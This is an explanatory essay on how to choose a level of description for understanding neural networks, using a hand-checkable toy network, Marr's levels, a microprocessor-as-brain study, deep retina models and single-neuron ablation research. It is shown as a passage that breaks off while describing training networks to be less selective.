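# Choosing a level of description for understanding neural networks

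## What a level of description is and why the choice is disputed

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Such networks recognise images, translate text and hold conversations. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it, but researchers disagree about how to explain what it does. Some study single elements, and others study whole layers, the statistics of the network's activity, the procedure it carries out, or the course of its training. Each of these is a level of description, meaning a choice of which parts or quantities an explanation refers to and which details it leaves out.

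Researchers in older sciences disagree less over this choice. Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that questions in those sciences usually belong to a known scale, such as the subatomic particle or the cell. In deep learning (the branch of AI that uses networks with many layers), it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from individual neurons, the interaction of layers, the training procedure or the data. Thompson (2021) notes in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that we know the exact mathematical function any given network computes. If a network still feels like a black box, that is because we want more than the function, and people differ in what else they want.

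### A network small enough to check by hand

A neuron, or unit, in such a network multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons that compute in the same step form a layer, and their activations are the next layer's inputs. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

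Here is a complete network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1) \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. Nobody has to find such weights by hand. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients that together make up a deep learning system: an architecture (the arrangement of neurons), a dataset, a task in the form of a loss that measures how wrong the outputs are, and a learning rule. The usual rule is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly, then moves the weight a small step the other way:

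$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, and $\eta$, the learning rate, for the size of the step.

Suppose the hidden neurons are already right but the output weight on $h_2$ is still −1. Inputs (1, 1) then give 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for each output weight is the error times the activation it multiplies, so it is 2 for the weight on $h_1$ and 1 for the weight on $h_2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the two weights move from 1 and −1 to 0.8 and −1.1, and the output falls from 1 to 0.5. The same step lowers the output for inputs (1, 0) from the correct value of 1 to 0.8, and a later step on that example pushes the weight on $h_1$ back up. With repeated steps over the four examples, the weights settle at 1 and −2. In ordinary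 training the hidden weights move too, because the procedure sends the error back through the network layer by layer.

### Five descriptions of it

Neuron by neuron, the account is short. $h_1$ counts the active inputs and $h_2$ detects the case where both are on.

A description of the layer treats the pair ($h_1$, $h_2$) as one point in a plane. The four possible inputs are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates the two corners whose answer is 1 from the two whose answer is 0. The hidden layer moves the corners to (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), where a straight line does separate the two groups. This description explains the result by where the points end up, and doesn't need to assign a separate role to either neuron. Textbooks describe large image networks in a similar way. *Learning to Play* (2026) says that the first hidden layer may encode edges, the next simple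 structures made of edges, and later layers noses or eyes and then faces. It cautions that the intermediate classes a network finds can look odd to a human who inspects them.

A statistical description requires knowing how often each input occurs. If all four inputs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits of information, the hidden layer 1.5 bits (it has three distinct states, one of them twice as common as each of the others) and the output 1 bit. These figures depend on both the network and the input frequencies. If (1, 1) never occurs and the other three inputs are equally likely, $h_2$ stays at zero and the hidden layer carries about 0.92 bits, even though the weights are unchanged.

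A fourth description gives the algorithm, which is to count the active inputs and cancel the count if it reaches two. Other algorithms also work. A different network, with $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, $h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ and $y = h_1 + h_2$, computes the size of the difference between the inputs and gives the same four answers. The two networks differ only on unusual inputs, such as (0.5, 0.5), where the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0.

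Finally, one can describe the network as the result of its training. Both sets of weights have zero error on the four examples, so the examples alone don't determine which set training reaches. Training may reach either set or neither, depending on the starting weights and the updates made to them.

All five descriptions are true of the counting network. It has only nine numbers (four hidden weights, two output weights and three biases), so nobody needs to choose between the descriptions, but anyone studying a network with billions of weights does.

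### The question at DeepMath

The Simons Foundation's *How Do Deep Networks of AI Learn?* put the choice as a string of questions after a conference called DeepMath. Should researchers look at one neuron at a time, or one layer? Should they examine statistical properties? Should they study networks as computer scientists study algorithms, as physicists model systems, or as engineers probe signals? (An engineer might feed in a known signal and measure how much of it survives, much as one tests an amplifier.)

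The conference met at the Princeton Club in New York on 31 October and 1 November 2019, after a smaller symposium in Princeton the year before. The talks in DeepMath's *Conference Program* cover most of the options for a level of description. Haim Sompolinsky, a theoretical neuroscientist, spoke on the geometry of computation in deep networks, and Yasaman Bahri of Google spoke on very wide networks. Michael Elad of the Technion spoke on sparse modelling, a signal-processing method that writes data as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora gave a keynote titled "Is Optimization the Right Language to Understand Deep Learning?", which is in effect a question about which level of description to use.

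The call for contributions from DeepMath (2019) invited work from computer science, engineering, mathematics, neuroscience, physics, psychology and statistics, arguing that practical results had run far ahead of formal understanding of a method that both machine learning and neuroscience now used. Stony Brook University's *DeepMath Conference on the Mathematical Theory of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a notice of the event, said that without rigorous analysis, networks were less useful for scientific questions and harder to design systematically. An engineer choosing a design and a neuroscientist using a network as a model of part of the brain need different things from a theory, and no single discipline had supplied both.

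Elad doubted that methods borrowed from other problems would simply carry over, and told the Simons Foundation that the field faced "a giant, dark monster". Arora was pleasantly surprised by how far theory had come in two years. The meeting became a series, and DeepMath's *Deep Math 2025 call for papers* (2025), for the seventh conference, lists the same seven disciplines.

### Marr's levels, and what they leave out

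The best-known scheme for sorting descriptions into levels comes from the study of vision. David Marr, who worked on sight in people and machines, explained it in *Vision* (1982) using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The top level is the computational theory, which describes what the device does and why that is the right thing to do. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr says that these conditions define addition. That is a little too strong, since the cube root of $a^3 + b^3$ also meets all four, but the example still shows how to justify a computation. The middle level is representation and algorithm. The register might hold prices as decimal numerals and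 add them column by column from the right, or it might use binary. The bottom level is the physical device. Gears, transistors or a child with a pencil can all carry out the same algorithm.

Marr thought the three levels constrain each other only loosely, so some phenomena can be explained at just one or two of them. The afterimage of a light bulb, for example, is explained mostly by physical mechanism. An explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, has to mention the two three-dimensional shapes that fit the drawing. He also observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and the two toy networks differ in this way on the input (0.5, 0.5).

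Using three levels was a choice. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, used four, placing a level for mechanisms such as adders and memories between the algorithm and the hardware. Not everyone accepted that the levels could be separated so easily. *Representation biases* (2025) points to a long discussion of how independent they are, citing Churchland and Sejnowski (1990) and McClamrock (1991).

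Some claims about neural networks fit clearly into one of Marr's levels. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who want research on networks to use all of the levels, give examples for a language model. The claim that the model can complete sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it first finds the subject, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, then picks the matching verb is algorithmic. The claim that a certain set of neurons encodes singular and plural is about implementation.

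"Layer" is harder to assign to one of Marr's levels. A layer is a piece of the machinery, which suggests implementation, but its activations are also the network's representation of the input at that stage, and its operation is one step of the procedure. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call it a trivial application of Marr to label the activations the representation and the pass from input to output the algorithm, because this leaves open which properties the activations stand for and what procedure the arithmetic carries out.

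"Statistics" fits even less well. The 1.5 bits in the hidden layer are a measurement, not a goal, a procedure or a physical part, and an argument at any of the three levels could use them. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues more generally that using a particular formalism does not necessarily commit anyone to a particular level.

Much of the trouble comes from the word "level", which covers two separate things. Marr's three are kinds of question. Neuron, layer and network are sizes of part, and one can put every one of Marr's questions to a part of any size. For the counting network:

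| Part | What does it compute? | By what steps? | In what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron $h_2$ | Whether both inputs are on | Add the inputs, subtract 1, cut off at zero | Two weights and a bias |
| Hidden layer | How many inputs are on, with a separate mark for "both" | Two weighted sums side by side | Four weights and two biases |
| Whole network | Whether exactly one input is on | Count, then cancel a count of two | All nine numbers |

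(The last column could equally well name the chip that runs the program. For a brain the neurons are the hardware, while for an artificial network they are software, and "implementation" can mean either.)

Marr himself used the word "level" both ways. A few pages before the cash register, he gives the example of gas in a bottle, which physicists describe by its temperature and pressure instead of with an equation for each particle. These descriptions differ only in size, because a gas has no task and so we can't ask "why" about it in the sense that we can about a cash register.

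### Two things to explain

A person who asks how a network works may want to know how the finished network turns an input into an output, or how training produced a network that does so. Thompson borrows terms from the philosophy of science to distinguish constitutive explanations, which describe a thing's parts and how they interact, from etiological explanations, which trace the causes that led to it. Neuroscientists mostly look for constitutive explanations, while machine learning researchers have mostly supplied etiological ones. Thompson thinks this difference accounts for some of the confusion when the two groups meet.

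Marr's levels can be applied to either the training process or the trained network, so they do not distinguish between the two. Davies and Khakzar discuss an earlier analysis of the Deep Q-Network, a system that learned to play video games. In that analysis, the computational level was the task of choosing actions that earn the most reward, the algorithmic level was the *learning* algorithm, and the implementation level was the choice of architecture, optimiser and settings. This description can be correct without explaining what the trained network represents while it plays.

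The two explanations are connected, however. The Simons Foundation reports that Arora and Bahri, working on different extreme cases, both came to think it misleading to separate a network's objective from the path its weights take in training. The toy example supports their view on a small scale, because both the counting network and the difference network satisfy the objective, and only the path determines which one training produces.

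### Four uses by which to judge a description

If several descriptions of a network can all be true, we have to compare them by what they are useful for. Four uses recur in the literature, and a description that works well for one can be useless for another.

A description may help predict how a network will behave on new inputs, or how a network not yet trained will turn out. The algorithm lets us predict the output for (0.5, 0.5), which the description "Outputs 1 when exactly one input is on" does not. For large systems, Nguyen's best examples of predictive descriptions are at a much coarser level. Scaling laws relate a network's final loss to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it, so developers can estimate that loss before paying for the training run, without referring to any neuron.

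Explaining a behaviour also requires an account of why it occurs and what would have happened under other conditions. There is always a risk that several plausible explanations fit the same behaviour, and Nguyen complains that researchers propose many of theirs after the fact instead of testing them in advance.

The third use is intervention, which requires knowing what to change to get a given effect. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the experimenter silences a part and checks how the output changes. Silencing $h_2$ in the counting network changes the answer for (1, 1) to 2, which is wrong. In the difference network, it makes the answer for (0, 1) wrong and does not affect (1, 1). Two networks that behave identically can therefore need different repairs, and an engineer could not tell from a description of behaviour alone which repair to make.

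The most demanding use is a guarantee, a statement that holds for every input in some range, not just typical ones. We can give one for the counting network because its output depends only on the sum of the inputs. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as the sum goes from 1 to 2. So for any inputs between 0 and 1, the output stays between 0 and 1, and changing each input by at most 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. Researchers have proved similar statements for real networks, but Nguyen reports that the methods remain hard to scale to modern architectures. The physics-like theory that Simon and colleagues hope for favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous bounds on the worst case. That preference is reasonable for planning a training run but poorly suited to certifying that a controller will never do a particular thing.

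## Neuroscience methods tested on a microprocessor and a retina

Nobody can check a description of a large network by hand, as anyone can with the counting network, so researchers need another reason to trust the method that produced it. One option is to try the method first on a system whose workings people already know. Two groups have done this with ideas from neuroscience. One group used a computer chip that engineers understand completely, and nearly every method failed. The other used models of the retina, which physiologists have partly worked out over decades, and learned a good deal about how the models work.

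### A chip treated as a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used neuroscience methods to study the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. (The Atari games console used a nearly identical chip.) They took the idea from Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist's methods would help fix a radio.

A group called Visual6502 had already removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. A transistor lets one electrical signal switch another on or off. With the full wiring diagram, a simulator can compute the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, a level of detail no neuroscientist has for a brain. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

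Jonas and Kording used the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each, enough for over 250 frames. The games ran without a player because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick.

They also decided in advance what a good answer would look like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the unit that adds the contents of two registers (small stores of one byte each). That unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this hierarchy, and the researchers tested whether methods from neuroscience would lead to it.

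### The Donkey Kong transistor

In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording held one transistor at a time in its "on" state and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One only | 186 | 5% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one of them is presumably off by one.)

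The 186 transistors in the last row are not specialized for particular games, even though jamming one might stop Donkey Kong and leave the other games running. The chip's transistors carry out small general functions that any program may use, and the games differ in which functions they need. Suppose a transistor passes the carry from one binary digit to the next when the chip adds two numbers. Jamming it will crash a game that needs that carry before its first frame, but a game that doesn't will start normally. The lesion result is correct about those three programs in their first moments but wrong as a description of the transistor's job, and Jonas and Kording expect that it would not carry over to other games.

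Tuning curves were also misleading. Neuroscientists often characterise a neuron by plotting how fast it fires against some property of the stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate over the previous 100 time steps against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording show play no direct part in setting it. Their rates probably vary between stages of the game, as does the brightness of the picture, which would make the two correlate.

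They then looked at correlations among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treats the transistors as independent fails badly at predicting how often many of them switch together. Neuroscientists have seen the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlation in neural recordings, and have hoped to learn from it how neurons interact. The chip produces it with very simple interactions, so we can infer little about the underlying mechanism from the pattern alone. Activity averaged over regions of the chip was no more informative. It had rhythms and a spread of frequencies much like those of brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation.

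Another method, Granger causality, tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict the future of another. Jonas and Kording applied it to recordings from parts of the chip whose functions they knew. The method correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds the results of arithmetic), but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

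Dimensionality reduction came closest to succeeding. It replaces thousands of activity traces with a few underlying ones that can be added together in different amounts to approximate the originals. Jonas and Kording applied one version, non-negative matrix factorisation, to all 3,510 transistors at once. They chose six underlying traces by hand, because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals of known purpose. One trace closely followed the chip's clock, another the clock's opposite phase, and a third the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The processor depends on all three signals, but identifying them doesn't explain how it adds or decodes an instruction.

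### Is the chip a fair test?

A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, whereas a brain evolved and a network's weights come from training. Jonas and Kording accept that this calls for caution, but argue that most of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can access every part of it. They see little reason to think that the same methods would be more informative when applied to a brain.

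That reply answers the objection that the brain is simply more complicated, but it is weaker against the objection that the methods assume something the chip lacks. For instance, averaging over a region makes sense if neighbouring elements share a function. A typical neuron also combines orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, prefers artificial networks as test subjects partly because their units sum many weighted inputs in parallel. This is close to the picture many neuroscientists already have of a population of neurons.

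The three games are a poor set of behaviours, as Jonas and Kording largely concede. All the recordings cover a game starting up, which leaves much of what the chip can do unused. The lesions would have told them more if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, or if they had controlled exactly which code it ran. They reply that neuroscientists face the same difficulty, since it is extremely hard to get an animal to do something that uses only one aspect of its brain. That is true of animals, but people who study artificial networks can choose any input they like. For them, the chip study shows why inputs should be chosen carefully and is only a weak argument against lesions.

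Jonas and Kording tested the "naïve use" of each method. A good physiologist who found a transistor that only Donkey Kong seemed to need would go on to try other programs. The study shows what the standard analyses yield on their own, which is a fair thing to test if people expect larger datasets to produce understanding by themselves.

### A network with the retina's layers

The retina is a thin sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye. Its photoreceptors respond to light and pass signals through bipolar cells to ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Amacrine cells modify the signals on the way. ON cells respond when light gets brighter, and OFF cells respond when it gets darker.

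The classical model of a ganglion cell, called a linear-nonlinear model, has one stage, which works like a single artificial neuron with the recent stimulus as its input. Neuroscientists call its weights a filter. The model works for simple artificial stimuli but not for natural scenes. Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, fitted a two-stage model to 40 minutes of responses to white noise (a flickering random pattern). It predicted spikes 53% better than the classical model, and its inner units resembled bipolar cells.

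McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, trained a convolutional network to predict the firing of salamander ganglion cells while the retina viewed photographs that jittered as they would with small eye movements. A convolutional network applies copies of the same filter across the whole image, much as cells of one type tile the retina. Accuracy rose with each added layer up to three and then levelled off. With 25 minutes of training data, the network outperformed a classical model trained on 60 minutes, even though overfitting was a greater risk for the network, which had about 150,000 parameters to the classical model's 4,000.

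Three is also the number one would guess from anatomy. Between the photoreceptors and the optic nerve there are three places where a strong threshold acts on the signal: the output ends of the bipolar cells, the output ends of the amacrine cells, and the firing of the ganglion cells. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, took this as the minimum for a model and gave it eight types of unit in each of its first two layers, the smallest number that came close to the best performance. Its predictions on new scenes approached the limit that the cells' own variability sets, since a real ganglion cell doesn't respond identically to the same film twice. (That limit is an estimate from five to ten repeats, and would rise with more.)

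A good fit does not guarantee that the inside of the model resembles the inside of the retina. Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked this against recordings from 43 bipolar and amacrine cells in other retinas, none of which were used in training. They matched each recorded cell to the most similar of the model's 16 types of unit. Picking the best of 16 favors the model, but they made a similar comparison between the recorded cells, and a cell's best match in the model was about as good as its best match among the other cells. The model does not match the retina's anatomy in every detail. The team did not claim that the first layer is the bipolar cells and the second the amacrine cells, and a single model unit can both excite and inhibit, which most retinal cells can't.

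### Finding the units that matter

The network was still hard to understand. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, calls deep networks the most successful models of neural responses so far, but says their flexibility makes them harder to interpret. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019), Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues asked whether such a model merely replaces one black box with another, and developed a method for simplifying it.

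They wanted to know how much each first-layer unit contributes to a given response. There is no fixed answer, because the later layers are nonlinear and a unit's influence depends on what the others are doing. So they started from a blank grey screen, which produces no response, and faded the stimulus in. At each point of the fade they computed how sensitive the output was to the unit. The average of these sensitivities, times the input that the unit receives from the full stimulus, is the unit's contribution:

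$$r = \sum_i A_i \qquad A_i = \left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial r}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{\alpha s} d\alpha\right](w_i \cdot s)$$

Here $r$ is the response, $s$ the stimulus, $\alpha$ the degree of fade from 0 to 1, $w_i$ the unit's weights and $z_i$ the sum it computes before applying its nonlinear function. The method is called integrated gradients, and its contributions add up exactly to the response.

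The counting network shows why we need to measure sensitivity throughout the fade. For inputs (1, 1) the output is 0, and both hidden neurons receive a weighted input of 2. The output's sensitivity to $h_1$ is 1 throughout the fade, so $h_1$ contributes 2. Its sensitivity to $h_2$ is 0 until the inputs are half faded in and −2 after that. The average is −1, so $h_2$ contributes −2, and the two contributions add up to the correct output of 0. If we measured sensitivity only near the start of the fade, $h_2$ would seem to contribute nothing and we would predict an output of 2.

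The first layer of the retina model has eight types of unit at 36 × 36 positions, or 10,368 units. The choice of stimulus greatly reduced the number of contributions to consider. When a flash fills the whole screen, all units of one type receive the same input, so Tanaka and colleagues added up their contributions to get eight numbers. A moving bar is uniform along its length, so adding up contributions in that direction gave 288. They kept the types with large contributions and built a small network from those alone.

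The connection strengths in this small network are the averaged sensitivities, and they change with the stimulus. When a moving bar reverses, some of them flip from positive to negative within a fraction of a second. The small network shows which cells drive a response and in which direction, but it doesn't explain how the stimulus changes the connection strengths, which is part of the computation.

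### What the small networks explained

Tanaka and colleagues applied the procedure to four responses that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli.

Two of them concern motion. The retina compensates for its slow signals by representing a moving bar slightly ahead of where the delay would otherwise put it. In the reduced model, the bar begins to excite cells before it reaches the centre of their receptive fields, and inhibition cuts off the trailing side of the activity, so the peak moves forward. When the bar suddenly reverses, ganglion cells near the turning point fire a burst together after a fixed delay. One type of unit in the model produces the burst, and a second type inhibits it more strongly the further the reversal is from the cell, which stops more distant cells from responding late. Both mechanisms broadly agree with models that other researchers had based on experiments.

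The other two responses show more of what the method can and can't establish. A larger change in brightness makes a ganglion cell respond sooner. The 2019 analysis attributed this, as the accepted theory already did, to a fast OFF pathway that excites the cell and a slower ON pathway that inhibits it and reduces the late part of the response. In 2023 Maheswaranathan and colleagues separated excitation from inhibition within each pathway and found the effect in both. That seemed to contradict older drug experiments, but when they looked at those results more closely, they found that the OFF pathway still responded sooner to larger changes with the ON pathway blocked. The revised account therefore fits the evidence better than the 2019 account, which the same kind of analysis had seemed to confirm.

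The last case is the omitted stimulus response. If a light flashes regularly and one flash is omitted, ganglion cells fire a large burst at about the time they would have responded to it, and the timing follows the rhythm of the flashes. Physiologists had two explanations. One required bipolar cells to adapt their own oscillation to the rhythm, and recordings suggest that they don't. The other reproduced a shift in the start of the burst but not in its peak. The reduced model of Tanaka and colleagues reproduced the shift in the peak with one OFF and two ON pathways. One ON pathway sums over several past flashes, so it contributes more when they come quickly, while the other responds only to the latest flash. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found three pathways, but two were OFF and one was ON. They built a simple two-stage network from only those three, and it reproduced the main features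 of the response. The disagreement is awkward because the teams overlap and their models are similar. Both teams presented their model as a hypothesis to test by experiment, which seems appropriate.

The full 2023 model reproduced seven known retinal responses after training on natural scenes alone. It failed on an eighth, in which certain cells respond to an object that moves against its background but not to movement of the whole scene. The training films contained only whole-image jitter, so the team trained new models on films of swimming fish, and these showed the response. The full model also takes in only the previous 400 milliseconds, so it can't capture slow adaptation, and it has far fewer types of unit than the retina's 50 or more types of interneuron.

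### Why the retina gave up more than the chip

Natural scenes alone do not explain the retina study's success, since Jonas and Kording also ran games on the chip, as an Atari did, and called this a naturalistic behaviour. The retina researchers fitted their model to natural scenes because these exercise more of the circuit. White noise produced mostly one pattern of contributions from the first layer, while natural scenes produced several, and models trained on white noise largely failed to show the omitted stimulus response. The researchers then analysed the fitted model using flashes and bars, which physiologists had designed to bring out one computation at a time. The three games did not exercise the whole chip, and they mixed too many operations to isolate an adder.

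Prior knowledge of the parts also helped. The retina teams knew roughly how many stages to expect and that cells come in types that tile the retina, so they could search among eight types instead of 10,368 units. Jonas and Kording deliberately did without such knowledge, and remark that they could have looked for adders if they had known that processors have them. Such knowledge isn't sufficient, though, since their test of Granger causality used known parts of the chip and still got some of the connections wrong.

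The two studies also set different standards. Jonas and Kording wanted an account of the whole hierarchy from transistors up to instructions, while the retina researchers wanted a good fit and plausible mechanisms for a handful of responses. Nobody yet understands the retina as fully as Jonas and Kording wanted to understand the chip. If the chip had been held to the retina study's standard, finding the clock and the read-write signal might have passed as a promising start. I suspect this explains a fair part of the contrast, but the Donkey Kong transistor would be a mistake under any standard.

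### Testing methods on artificial networks

A further worry about the retina result is that three of the four mechanisms matched theories the researchers already knew. People who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing, as the revision of the accepted theory of response timing suggests. Lindsay applies this worry more generally. Jonas and Kording valued the chip because its workings are known, but she sees an advantage in nobody knowing in advance how a trained network works, because finding an unexpected mechanism is stronger evidence for a method than recovering a familiar one.

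To check whether a method was right, Lindsay proposes acting on the description it produces and seeing what happens. She grades the outcomes from lowest to highest. The analysis may give nothing interpretable, some intuition but nothing to act on, a clear idea for an experiment, or an idea that the experiment then supports. In her example, a network classifies images of handwritten digits with various kinds of noise added. A form of dimensionality reduction splits a layer's activity into components that vary with the digit and components that vary with the noise. If the split is real, removing the noise components should make the network better at recognising digits. If accuracy doesn't improve, the split only fitted the data.

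She wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and publish every result, because a method that fails in most laboratories will look reliable if those failures go unpublished. The scheme is poorly suited to methods that measure rhythms or internal noise, because ordinary artificial networks have neither.

The proposal is sensible, but its value depends on which experiment counts as confirmation. Someone who believes a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong can predict that disabling it will stop Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, repeat the test, and be right. Testing a prediction about a program outside the original three, such as a few lines of code that only add numbers, would expose the mistake.

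## Describing a network by its single neurons

Every transistor in the 6502 microprocessor has a function, but jamming them one at a time did not reveal those functions. Neurons look more promising because researchers have repeatedly found some, in brains and in artificial networks, whose activity seems to have an obvious meaning. People disagree about whether these neurons explain how a network works or are just the easiest to describe.

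### Neurons or populations

Neuroscientists debated this first. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in particular places. Horace Barlow (1972) drew a general doctrine from such findings in *Single Units and Sensation*. He argued that describing what makes each nerve cell fire and how it affects other cells is enough to understand what the nervous system does. He also proposed that sensory systems represent a scene as completely as they can with as few active cells as possible.

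The case against relying on single neurons grew stronger once researchers could record from hundreds of cells at once. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that neuroscientists had focused on single cells partly because they couldn't record many together. Cells with clear preferences turned out to be fairly uncommon, and those with ambiguous preferences often carry a good deal of information about the task, especially when analysed as a group.

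In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021), David Barack and John Krakauer name the two positions after Charles Sherrington and John Hopfield. On the Sherringtonian view, specific neurons and their connections explain cognition. On the Hopfieldian view, cognition is explained by movement within a space of possible population activity, and the identity of the neurons is secondary. Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view.

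Silencing one chosen neuron to test either view is hard in an animal but takes a line of code in an artificial network.

### Measuring selectivity

To run that experiment, researchers needed a number for how clear a neuron's preference is. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted one from neuroscience. For each class of input, such as dogs or ships, they averaged the neuron's activation over all test images of that class, and then computed

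$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the highest of the class averages and $\mu_{-max}$ is the average over all the other classes. Suppose a neuron averages 6 for dogs and 1, 2 and 3 for cats, ships and trucks. The other classes average 2, so its selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that is equally active for every class scores 0, and one that is active for a single class scores 1.

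In the counting network, selectivity is a poor guide to which neuron matters more. The network's two classes are "exactly one input on" and "none or both on". The neuron $h_1$ averages 1 for both classes, so its selectivity is 0. The neuron $h_2$ averages 0 for the first class and 0.5 for the second, so its selectivity is 1. Anyone who ranked the neurons by this index would study $h_2$ and ignore $h_1$, even though silencing $h_1$ spoils three of the network's four answers and silencing $h_2$ spoils only one.

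### Removing one neuron at a time

Morcos and colleagues found much the same in real networks. They used a small network that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). In the convolutional networks, they treated all the copies of one filter as a single unit. They set each unit's activation to zero in turn and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

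In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. The ImageNet network also gave no evidence that more selective units matter more. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods that explain a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

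Removing units was still useful, but what it showed didn't depend on what any unit responded to. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they can only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as units were removed. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with different training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. A developer could therefore estimate which network will generalise best without setting aside test data, at least on a dataset this simple.

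Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the removals and measured accuracy on each class separately. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that was most active for beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that was active for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. A fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 changes overall accuracy by about 0.06 of a point, so an experimenter who looks only at the total won't notice it.

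With 365 classes, the worst-hit one would look bad even if the damage were random. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues compared removing units with removing random directions in the layer's activation space. Removing a direction means deleting one weighted combination of the units' activations. Random directions did less damage to any single class than units did. The damage from removing units also made sense, since removing the bed unit hurt the classes in which beds matter.

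It is less clear how well selectivity predicts this damage. Zhou and colleagues describe the relation between a unit's selectivity and the harm to its worst-hit class as strong. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, put the correlation at about 0.22 in magnitude and call it relatively weak. They note that some highly selective units were critical for a class but many were unimportant. Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class would suffer most. A simple classifier given only a unit's selectivity for each class was right 38% of the time in networks it hadn't been trained on, far better than guessing among 365 classes. Selectivity seems to be a fair guide to which class a unit matters to most, but a poor guide to how much the unit matters.

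### Training networks to be less selective

Whatever the measure, removing a unit can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units, because the rest of the network learned its weights with that unit present. Removal can also miss an important property that several units share, because the remaining units compensate for the missing one.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, got round this by changing what the networks learned. They added a term to the loss:

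$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \, \mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units, excluding the output layer, whose units must be selective because each stands for a class. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity during training, and a positive one rewards it.

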